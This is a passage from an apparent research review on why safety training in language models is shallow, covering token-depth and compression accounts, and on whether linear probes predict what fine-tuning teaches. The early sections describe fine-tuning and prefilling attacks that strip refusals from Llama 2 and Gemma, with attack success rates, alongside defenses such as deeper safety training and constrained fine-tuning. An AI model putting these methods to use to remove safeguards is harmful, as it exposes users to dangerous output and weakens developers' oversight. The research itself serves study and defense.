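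### The first few tokens

In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions one token at a time. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and fed both models the request plus the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer. Each model then gives a probability *p*(*v*) to every possible next token *v*. The KL divergence measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

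KL(*k*) = Σᵥ *p*_safe(*v*) log [ *p*_safe(*v*) / *p*_base(*v*) ]

The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose the safety-trained model opens with a refusal with probability 0.99 and the base model does so with probability 0.10. If all other openings count as one alternative, the divergence is 2.2. If, twenty tokens into the harmful answer, the safety-trained model switches to a refusal with probability 0.12 and the base model with probability 0.10, the divergence there is only 0.002. Qi and colleagues found this kind of pattern in Llama 2 and in Google's Gemma.

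The first tokens have a large effect on the rest of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting a base model's answer with a refusal phrase reduced the harmfulness rate from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. A base model has learned from ordinary text how refusals continue. Conversely, when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the safety-trained Llama model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

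An extreme case shows how a model can look safe after a tiny change. Safety training could reduce the probability of the first harmful token to zero and leave everything after it alone:

*p*(harmful answer) = *p*(first token) × *p*(rest | first token) = 0 × 1 = 0

Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. When developers later optimize the model on its own answers, it already opens with a refusal, so it rarely produces harmful continuations that could be penalized.

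Two later papers add explanations based on gradients. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), the opening of an answer largely determines how it continues, which makes the gradients at later positions small. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points out that early tokens influence all later predictions, so the weights that control early tokens receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

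The same concentration helps explain the speed of harmful fine-tuning. If the model gives a target token probability *p*, the loss on that token is −log *p*, and the gradient on its score (the number the model converts into a probability) has size 1 − *p*. A safety-trained model might give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9 and a gradient of 0.999. A token in the middle of the same answer might have a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4. The gradients are therefore largest on the tokens that refusal depends on. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, losses and gradients were largest at the first few positions, and the model's probabilities changed most there.

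Harmless data also produced large early gradients. Chat models are very confident in openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas a dataset of summaries or database queries goes straight to the answer. Training a model to drop such openings takes large steps, which may accidentally disturb refusals. Consistent with this hypothesis, the attack success rate on a dataset of dialogue summaries reached 22.1% after ten gradient steps and only 25.5% after more than 600.

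### Making safety training deeper

If thinness causes the fragility, deeper safety training should reduce it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. In about half the training examples, a refusal followed the start of a harmful answer, up to 100 tokens long. The model then diverged more from the base model at later tokens. When its answer was made to begin with five harmful tokens, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%.

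The deeper model also held up better under fine-tuning, but its protection against harmful data was only partial. After training on the harmless dialogue summaries, its attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. After training on 100 harmful examples, the rates were 55.2% and 88.9%. Qi and colleagues could only add the deeper safety training on top of Meta's existing safety training, and building it in from the start might work better.

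Their other intervention left the model as it was and changed the fine-tuning. They multiplied the gradient for each token *y*ₜ by a weight

*w*ₜ = 2σ( −*β*ₜ log [ *p*_new(*y*ₜ) / *p*_old(*y*ₜ) ] )

where *p*_old and *p*_new are the token's probabilities before and during fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable. A large *β* makes it shrink quickly. Once the probability has grown by a factor of 2.7, the weight is 0.24 for *β* = 2 but still 0.95 for *β* = 0.1. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the constraint applied mainly to the first five tokens. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps.

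The next table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the two changes separated. The 100 obedience examples are an expanded version of the 2023 paper's set of ten.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary training | Gradual start only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| 100 obedience examples | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
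| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

For harmful examples, the constraint accounted for most of the reduction in the rate. Focusing it on early tokens was also essential, because a weak constraint on all tokens left the rate at 86.2%. A strong constraint on all tokens lowered it to 0.5% but prevented the model from learning much else. After fine-tuning on math problems, the model's accuracy was 2.1%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training.

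The results for harmless data support the token-depth account less clearly. With dialogue summaries, the gradual start alone provided nearly all the protection, and the constraint alone provided almost none. Large early steps seem to cause this damage, but not necessarily only through the opening words.

Other evidence suggests that the opening words of a response only partly explain why safety training is easy to undo. *Safety Offset Learning* mentions a fine-tuning attack that defeats defenses acting only on the first tokens.

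Safety training can also be made deeper. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method did, and the difference was nearly as large between tokens 20 and 100 of the response. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that models that reason about safety before answering diverge strongly from the base model throughout their responses. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the divergence is spread over a passage in which the model assesses the request, and it peaks near the decision. These measurements don't show how much the added depth raises the number of harmful examples needed to undo the training, and the 55.2% for Qi and colleagues' deeper model suggests that the gain may be modest.

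### The pull of pretraining

The other version of the thinness view is about amounts of data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a compression program. As with description length, better predictions mean fewer bits, so lowering the training loss is the same as shortening the code. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, so when it has to compress several datasets at once, it does best overall by favoring the largest.

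Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller safety data and D₃ a small amount of new data. Ji and colleagues proved that as D₃ grows, the model compresses both of the older datasets less well, but at very different rates:

(rate of loss on D₂) ≈ *k* × (rate of loss on D₁), where *k* = |D₁| / |D₂|

The result gives only the order of magnitude. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, compression of the safety data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. The same force acts on both springs and stretches the less stiff one more.

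The theorem describes a model that learns from all three datasets together. In practice, developers train on them in sequence, and the gradients during fine-tuning come only from the new data, so the theorem doesn't predict how many gradient steps a reversal takes. It also assumes that the data follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory.

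Their first experiment tested whether it is easier to train a model back toward an earlier version of itself than forward toward a later one. They saved a base model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and the reverse. Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also use different target texts, so part of the gap may reflect how predictable each set is.

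The second experiment comes closer to measuring how many examples it takes to remove a behavior. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower during the second round of training. The fall was steep at first and then slowed, as it should if a model returns to its pretraining distribution and then resists leaving it. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If this holds generally, such models should lose fine-tuned behaviors after fewer examples.

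Later experiments support only part of this account. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) also trained models in one direction and then in the other. The models quickly returned to their starting behavior, whether the first stage was safety training or harmful training, but the length of that stage made little difference to the return. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, models trained on 10,000 extra safety examples held up somewhat better than those trained on 256, the opposite of what Ji and colleagues found. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Guo and colleagues followed the safety training with harmless data, while Ji and colleagues used unsafe answers.

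Huang and colleagues also found that earlier training still affects a model after it has been reversed. They trained a behavior in, reversed it until the model scored about the same as at the start, and then trained it in again. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the model relearned the behavior. A pull toward the pretraining distribution does not explain this, since the models' scores had already returned to about their starting level.

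In Huang and colleagues' own theory, a model reverts faster if its trained answers are narrow, meaning that they resemble one another. In the simplest version, the force behind the reversion grows with Σ *p*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ is the probability of each possible next token among the safe answers. If every answer opens with the same token, the sum is 1. If ten opening tokens are equally likely, it is 0.1. To test the theory, they trained models on four sets of safe answers, from a fixed template to a wide range of styles. Models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when compared at equal levels of safety. This result agrees with the theory, but the experiment did not measure the force itself, which is intractable to compute for a large language model.

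### Why some cases need more examples than others

Thin safety training is a good explanation for why refusals disappear after few examples, but it may not explain why one model needs ten examples and another fifty. If all safety training were equally thin, we would not expect such differences. Yet the two models that Qi and colleagues tested in 2023 were far apart at ten examples, and the point at which refusal began to collapse varied across the six models that Lee and colleagues tested.

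Some refusals can also be weaker than others within one model. In their 2023 experiments with harmless data, Qi and colleagues found that safety declined unevenly across 11 categories of harm. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were among the weaker categories in both models and with every dataset. The token-depth account does not obviously explain this unevenness if refusals in all categories start with the same few words. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers may have used less safety data for some categories, or that the pretraining data may have been uneven. Both suggestions fit the compression account. A geometric explanation is also possible, since models may represent some kinds of harm less distinctly than others.

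Emergent misalignment varies even more between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, both among the largest. Greater reversion in larger models would fit the compression account, although emergent misalignment involves new harmful behavior on unrelated questions as well as the loss of refusals.

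The thinness view can explain such variation if safety training can be more or less thin. Its depth in tokens, the variety of the safety data and the ratio of pretraining data to safety data can all be measured before any harmful fine-tuning, so each could be tested against probe accuracy as a predictor of the number of examples needed. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the compression account to individual examples. It proposes that reversion comes mainly from examples with large gradients, where the model's predictions are far from the fine-tuning target. If so, the number of examples needed would depend on the examples as well as the model.

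Beyond refusal, the token-depth account applies only to behaviors that the first words of an answer decide, and it does little to explain why teaching a new skill takes thousands of examples. The compression account is broader and should apply to anything learned by fine-tuning, which the film-review results support. But being a small, late addition to the model does not by itself make something fragile. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on a set of news articles, which raised its score on questions about them from 32.1 to 39.4. After fine-tuning on the same 100 Alpaca examples that broke its refusals, the model still scored 37.9, so it kept most of the new knowledge.

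### Whether thinness is itself geometric

Defenders of the geometric view can accept all the evidence that safety training is thin and argue that geometry explains why thin training works. If a base model did not already distinguish harmful from harmless requests, a small change to the opening words of its responses could not make it refuse the right ones. Lee and colleagues found that probes on base models make this distinction with scores above 0.9. Safety training may be thin because the concept was already linearly readable and the model only had to connect it to an output.

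There is evidence that a model can still represent its answer as harmful even when that representation no longer stops it from continuing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a response. Harmful and harmless responses are linearly separable in the hidden states at those tokens, and become more separable as the response gets longer. The hidden states of the generated text give a much weaker signal.

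Fine-tuning also leaves much of the internal refusal signal in place. Guo and colleagues converted the hidden states at each layer into scores for refusing and complying words. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher. This fits the finding that refusal returned after ten safety examples. They also replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer hidden state with that of the safety-trained model, which restored 96.9% of the difference between the refusal and compliance scores. A model computes its next token directly from the final-layer state, so this result is less informative than it may seem.

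*Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that replacing a fine-tuned model's intermediate hidden states with those from its version before fine-tuning can reverse the trained behavior, even though the remaining fine-tuned layers still produce the response. The later layers can evidently still use the old hidden states. In this sense, thinness is a property of the model's internals, measured in layers instead of tokens. But the swap tests compatibility between two versions of a model, which a linear probe for harm does not measure.

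An experiment can separate the two explanations only if it varies either the depth of training or the readability of the concept and holds the other fixed. The deeper training by Qi and colleagues comes close. The concept of a harmful request was probably about as readable after 256 more safety examples as before, yet the same 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% without the extra training. Depth apparently matters even when readability stays roughly the same. The converse experiment would give a model equally shallow training on several concepts that differ in readability, then count the examples needed to undo the training on each.

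## The view that probes do not forecast what training will do

Skeptics doubt that how well a probe can read a concept would predict much about training, even in a well-designed experiment. Part of a probe's accuracy can come from the probe itself, and a model may never use the information that a probe finds. In one large study of image networks, probe scores also ranked some networks quite differently than fine-tuning results did.

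### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe trained to label each word's part of speech could score well even if the model represented nothing about grammar. Hidden states usually reveal which word the model is reading, so the probe could memorize that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. A probe for harmful requests could likewise learn that words such as "bomb" signal harm.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. For parts of speech, it works as follows:

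1. Draw a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, from the same 45 tags as in the real task. If "dog" draws "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence.
2. Train one probe on the real tags and an identical probe on the random ones.
3. Test both on new sentences and subtract the second accuracy from the first. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The tag for "dog" is random, so a probe can predict it only by memorizing it. Hewitt and Liang ran this test on ELMo, a 2018 language model.

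| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have reached almost all of that accuracy by memorizing. Even the linear probe memorized a good deal. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe without the layer representing grammar any better.

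They also found that training on fewer sentences made part-of-speech probes more selective. The real tags apparently take fewer examples to learn than the random ones, and description length measures this kind of difference.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that control tasks look nothing like natural language, since in a control task a word like "love" can never be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on a control task's random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

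Researchers still use the idea, often in adapted form. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with controls trained on shuffled labels. It shuffles labels only among hidden states at the same position in the model's written reasoning, because the position itself could give away the answer. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen. A careful study can therefore check for memorization, and the problem doesn't discredit probes in general.

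### Information that the model does not use

A selective probe can still find information that does not affect the model's behavior. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this by making a property useless during training. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as "A man sold something" follows from "A man sold his car". For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer.

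They trained one network on these pairs and another on an equal number of ordinary pairs, froze both, and trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences. In a typical case, the probe scored 82.8% on the network whose task did not require tense and 82.9% on the other. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the vectors started out random, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The networks were small and of an older design. The probes had a hidden layer, so the figures do not measure linear readability.

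In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead removed a property from a trained model and checked whether its predictions got worse. Suppose a hidden state is (4, 3) and a linear probe uses the first coordinate to tell whether a word begins a phrase. Setting that coordinate to zero gives (0, 3), and the probe no longer works. A new probe might find the same information in another direction, so Elazar and colleagues trained one, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered states to the layer that predicts words. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

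They applied this to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. Before any removal, it predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
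| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Across six linguistic properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how important that property was for word prediction. Phrase boundaries were easy to read with a probe, but removing them did not harm word prediction, while removing parts of speech harmed it a lot.

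That last result is weaker than it looks. The names have the highest probe accuracy, but a probe that never predicted a name would score 86.1%. If we subtract from each probe accuracy the score for always guessing the most common label, the rank correlation with the damage rises from about zero to 0.77. It falls to about 0.5 if we also subtract the damage caused by removing random directions. With only six properties, none of these correlations is reliable.

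The phrase-boundary result also has limits. Elazar and colleagues removed phrase-boundary information just before the final prediction, so earlier layers may already have used it. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's original training, removing it lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, somewhat more than removing random directions did.

These experiments show that a model does not necessarily rely on a concept just because a probe can read it. But they test the model's current behavior, which fine-tuning changes. On the geometric view, a concept that is readable but unused is the ideal candidate for elicitation with few examples. Evidence against that view would have to show that the model still doesn't learn to use such a concept when fine-tuned on a few examples. Neither study fine-tuned its models to test this.

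### Linear scores and fine-tuned scores

*A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) presents a more direct challenge. The study used 17 image networks of similar size, pretrained on the same photographs by different methods. Each network learned 19 new tasks, including recognizing pets, detecting tumors and counting objects, from 1,000 labeled images per task. Zhai and colleagues trained each network in two ways, once with a linear classifier on frozen features (in effect a linear probe) and once by fine-tuning all the weights.

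The table gives average accuracy over the 19 tasks for eight of the networks.

| Pretraining | Type | Linear classifier | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | Supervised | 57.1% | 65.6% |
| 10% of labels, plus predicting rotations | Semi-supervised | 52.6% | 64.8% |
| Predicting how an image is rotated | Self-supervised | 46.8% | 59.5% |
| Predicting the relative position of patches | Self-supervised | 41.8% | 50.8% |
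| Solving jigsaws of image patches | Self-supervised | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| BigBiGAN | Generative | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Conditional BigGAN | Generative | 42.5% | 35.3% |
| Variational autoencoder | Generative | 28.4% | 37.5% |

Zhai and colleagues concluded that linear evaluation is "a poor proxy for overall reduced sample complexity", meaning that it is a poor guide to whether a network will need fewer examples. The conditional BigGAN beat the jigsaw network by 2.5 points with a linear classifier but trailed it by almost 16 points after fine-tuning. The semi-supervised network was well behind the supervised one with a linear classifier, yet fine-tuning nearly closed the gap.

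Failed training runs explain part of the BigGAN's reversal. On three tasks, its fine-tuned accuracy was no better than chance, although a linear classifier on the same network did far better. Even without those tasks, the BigGAN averages about 41% after fine-tuning and the jigsaw network about 51%, so part of the reversal remains.

In the published averages, only 14 of the 136 possible pairs among the 17 networks change order between the two methods. Nine of these pairs involve BigBiGAN or the conditional BigGAN. Linear scores averaged over many tasks therefore rank the networks fairly well. The two methods disagree more on individual tasks, and Zhai and colleagues found low correlations on many tasks that involved medical images, satellite images or the layout of a scene.

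A linear classifier can score poorly on a task even when pretraining has made that task much easier to learn. On one task, reading digits from photographs of house numbers, a linear classifier on the supervised network reached 50.5%. Fine-tuning the same network reached 86.3%, compared with 59.3% for a network trained from scratch.

### A counterexample from synthetic text

Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, disputes the related idea that a model that has learned more structure from its pretraining data should do better on unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs. Li generated two artificial datasets in which each sequence opens with a long patterned stretch and ends with six tokens. In an informative ending, two of those tokens determine a label. Dataset A has more strongly patterned openings than dataset B, but only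 10% of its endings are informative, compared with 95% in B.

Li trained a small language model on each dataset and scored it by how well it compressed new sequences of the same kind. The model trained on A, whose patterns are highly predictable, scored better. Li then froze both models, trained a probe with one hidden layer on each to predict the label, and tested the probes on sequences with altered openings. In two of three runs, the probe on the model trained on B did better, by 25 and 47 percentage points. In the third, the probe on the model trained on A was ahead by less than one point.

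Further runs removed one difference between the datasets at a time. When the endings were equally informative, A still led on the compression score by as much as before, but the average gap in probe accuracy fell to 0.6 points. Predictable patterns can evidently raise the score without helping on the task. When the openings were identical, B's advantage was only 1.6 points, even though its endings were still far more informative. The large gaps in the main experiment therefore seem to require both differences, which Li's account does not fully explain.

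Li presents the result as proof that such reversals can happen, not that they are common. It is even weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because Li did no fine-tuning and probe accuracy was the outcome, not the predictor. The measure that failed was also a compression score for a whole dataset, computed without reference to any task, whereas linear readability is measured for one named concept.

### Measuring inductive bias instead

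If probe accuracy is unreliable, researchers could measure something closer to what they want to know. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that the point of pretrained representations is to let models learn from fewer examples. They propose measuring how strongly a representation favors the right solution before the data settle the matter. Their measure is the Bayesian evidence:

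evidence = ∫ p(labels | hidden states, *w*) p(*w*) d*w*

Here *w* stands for the probe's weights, and p(*w*) is how plausible each setting of them is before training. The evidence is the probability that weights drawn at random from p(*w*) produce the correct labels.

Suppose there are four yes-or-no labels, which makes 16 possible labelings. A very flexible probe might make all 16 equally likely, so its evidence is 1/16. If the hidden states are well organized, a simpler probe might produce only two labelings, one of them correct, so its evidence is 1/2. A probe that is too simple to produce the correct labeling gets zero. The measure therefore penalizes probes that are too simple or more flexible than necessary. Immer and colleagues compare representations using the best probe for each.

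On 28 language tasks, random representations never ranked above pretrained ones, though they sometimes wrongly do in ordinary probing. For tasks about individual words and the relations between them, the best probe was seldom linear, and even linear probes could overfit. The older fastText word vectors, which ignore context, had higher evidence than BERT for verb tense, but BERT was better for grammatical relations.

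But Immer and colleagues still compute the evidence for a probe on frozen hidden states. It corrects for the probe's flexibility but doesn't predict how the model's own weights will change, so the house-number problem could arise here too.

### Running a short pilot

Another alternative is to start fine-tuning and extrapolate from the first steps. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, studied when this works. They call the pilot runs "probes", but no linear classifier on hidden states is involved. After a pilot of *c* steps, they model the uncertainty about the final result as

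uncertainty = *L* + *K* *c*^(−α)

The constant *L* is the uncertainty that no pilot can remove, *K* sets the size of the removable part, and α determines how quickly a longer pilot removes it. Halving the removable part takes a pilot twice as long if α is 1, and 16 times as long if α is 1/4. Luo and colleagues proved that, once training has settled into a regular phase, the removable part cannot shrink faster than some power of *c*.

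They fitted this formula to low-rank fine-tuning of five language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 1,500 runs for each task and pilot length. The tasks fell into three groups:

- For tasks such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews, facts known before training were nearly enough to predict the result, so pilots added little.
- For school math problems, a short pilot gave unstable predictions, and longer ones were worth the cost.
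- For tasks with noisy or ambiguous labels, *L* was so large that even long pilots helped little.

Pilots of 25 steps put 69% of tasks in the same group as the full analysis did. The share rose to 90% at 100 steps and then leveled off. These percentages don't measure how accurately a pilot predicts the final score.

Luo and colleagues did not test refusals or other safety behaviors, which may change too quickly for a pilot to help. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, Llama 2 lost most of its refusals within four steps, so a 25-step pilot would have taken longer than the change it was meant to predict. When a behavior changes this fast, a researcher can simply run the fine-tuning and count the examples needed. A prediction from hidden states would still be useful for screening many behaviors at once, or for explaining why some take more examples than others.

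### Ranking models and ranking concepts

Defenders of the geometric view can accept most of this. The benchmark by Zhai and colleagues compares networks that differ in much more than readability. Other differences, such as the initial weights in Anguita and colleagues' theory, also affect fine-tuning, which makes probe accuracy a poor general score for ranking models. These differences disappear when comparing concepts within a single model trained with a single recipe, and more readable concepts might still need fewer examples in that case.

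The benchmark's figures give this reply some support. For the supervised network, the rank correlation between linear and fine-tuned accuracy across the 19 tasks is about 0.9. Part of that correlation must come from differences in task difficulty, since choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among 397, whatever the method. The house numbers are an exception even within this network, so low linear accuracy does not always mean that fine-tuned accuracy will be low.

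A fairer test would compare concepts with the same number of labels and similar difficulty, and count the examples needed instead of measuring accuracy at 1,000 examples. Immer and colleagues cite experiments of roughly this kind on language models, in which the amount of fine-tuning data needed depended on how easy the relevant feature was to extract compared with a misleading one.

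## Does linear readability predict what fine-tuning generalizes?

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiments that Immer and colleagues cite. The experiments were motivated by a puzzle from earlier research, in which BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, often relied on shared words alone. For example, it judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's hidden states with over 90% accuracy, and about a tenth of the training examples with shared words contradicted the shortcut.

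### When a more readable shortcut competes

Lovering and colleagues built 20 grammar tasks. In each, a target feature always determines the label, and a spurious feature usually accompanies the target. In one task, the target is whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves the spurious feature in place, so the new sentence is a counterexample to the rule that the spurious feature predicts the label.

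They fine-tuned five models on sets of about 2,000 sentences, of which 0% to 50% were counterexamples. For each task, they recorded the lowest percentage at which a model became nearly perfect. In a set of 2,000 sentences, the lowest nonzero rate, 0.1%, is two counterexamples, and 50% is a thousand. The recorded rate is therefore close to an example count, but it counts only the counterexamples.

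Their predictor compares the description lengths of the two features:

relative extractability = *L*(spurious) / *L*(target)

If encoding the labels takes 200 bits for the spurious feature and 400 for the target, the ratio is 0.5 and the target is harder to extract. A model should need fewer counterexamples when the ratio is higher. The table shows rank correlations with the rate of counterexamples needed across the 20 tasks.

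| Model | Description length of target alone | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.67 |
| Small network on GloVe word vectors | 0.36 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.50 |

Relative extractability predicted the need for counterexamples fairly well, especially in BERT. The target's own description length was a much weaker predictor, and it was useless for GPT-2, which is the closest in design to today's chat models of the five models tested. The number of examples that a readable concept requires therefore also depends on whether an even more readable feature fits the same labels.

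An experiment on artificial data shows how large the effect can be. A small network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was to check for the number 2. When the target was whether the sequence contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect as a 2, 200 counterexamples among 200,000 sequences were enough for the network to stop using the shortcut. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the sequences were counterexamples.

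But Lovering and colleagues computed description length by training a classifier "without freezing any parameters", which amounts to fine-tuning, so it does not measure linear readability. For the grammar tasks, they measured the target's description length by how easily a classifier could tell counterexamples from sentences with both features. The fine-tuned model has to learn the same distinction, so it is less surprising that description length predicts how the model generalizes. They also note that they did not establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

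The timing of the measurement also matters, because a probe fitted after fine-tuning can give a misleading picture of what the model uses. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, used linear probes to detect shared words in BERT's representations of sentence pairs. The probe's accuracy was 77.4% before fine-tuning and 88.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning designed to discourage the model from using shared words as a shortcut raised its score on sentences built to defeat that shortcut from 38.9% to 75.3%, which suggests it relied on the shortcut less. Yet the probe detected shared words more accurately than before, at 93.6%.

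### Forecasting scores from three probes

In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) probed models before fine-tuning them. They used five pretrained models and damaged copies of four of them, made by training on scrambled text, for a total of 25. They probed each model at 12 layers for seven properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular, which gave 84 probe accuracies for each model. A regression on three of these accuracies predicted fine-tuned scores on six language tasks, with errors 42% to 81% smaller than those of a regression on random numbers. Linear probes did almost as well as the best of the several kinds of probe tested.

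These forecasts are less impressive than they seem, because Zhu and colleagues searched all roughly 95,000 possible sets of three for the best one on each task. With only 25 models to fit, some sets will do well by chance. Using all 12 layers for a single property requires no such search. It reduced errors by about 40% on average but increased them by 20% in one case.

Scrambled text can lower both the probe scores and the fine-tuned scores of the damaged copies, which produces a correlation without showing that one property helps a model learn another. The study also ranks models instead of concepts.

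### Turning Paris into a crab

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, compared concepts within a single model. They built new relations from ones that models had learned in pretraining. For example, they took the relation that maps places to continents and replaced each continent with a random animal. If Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", then Paris maps to "crab" and Tokyo to "zebra".

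Mehri and Schütze fine-tuned each model on some of the places without mentioning continents, and tested it on the rest. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can get Munich right by using its knowledge that both cities are in Europe. It could not have learned the answer in pretraining, since the labels are random. They call facts *active* if they support this kind of generalization and *inert* if the model can recall them but cannot build on them in the task at hand.

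The training prompts presented the animals as emblems in a novel, so the model was learning about a fictional world rather than false facts about the real one. Each fact had five wordings, four for training and one for testing. Fine-tuning updated all the weights and made 20 passes over the data, so the model was trained on each fact 80 times. Every model reached perfect accuracy on its training subjects, so failures on new subjects were not due to too little training.

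For each relation and model, there are three measurements:

- *Generalization* is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the new labels of held-out subjects.
- *Recall* is the original model's accuracy on the original answers, such as "Europe" for Paris.
- *Pre-linearity* is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the original answers from the original model's hidden states. It is a form of linear readability.

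All three give equal weight to each possible answer, regardless of how often it is the correct one. A model that is right about 90 European places and wrong about 10 Asian ones scores 50%, not 90%.

The probe reads the hidden state *h* at the last token of the subject's name. It first reduces *h* to 16 numbers:

*z*ₖ = *v*ₖ · (*h* − *μ*) / *σ*ₖ, for *k* = 1, …, 16

Here *μ* is the average hidden state, the *v*ₖ are the 16 directions along which the hidden states vary most (the principal components), and *σ*ₖ is the spread along each direction. A linear classifier turns the resulting numbers into a probability for each answer. The number of coordinates had to be reduced because some relations had as few as 25 fine-tuning subjects, and a linear probe with thousands of coordinates could fit almost any labels for so few subjects.

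Limiting the probe to 16 components also gives a low score to any concept that lies along a minor direction. Such concepts can be hard to learn from few examples, so pre-linearity may be a better predictor than the accuracy of an unrestricted probe.

To avoid flattering the probe, Mehri and Schütze used nested cross-validation:

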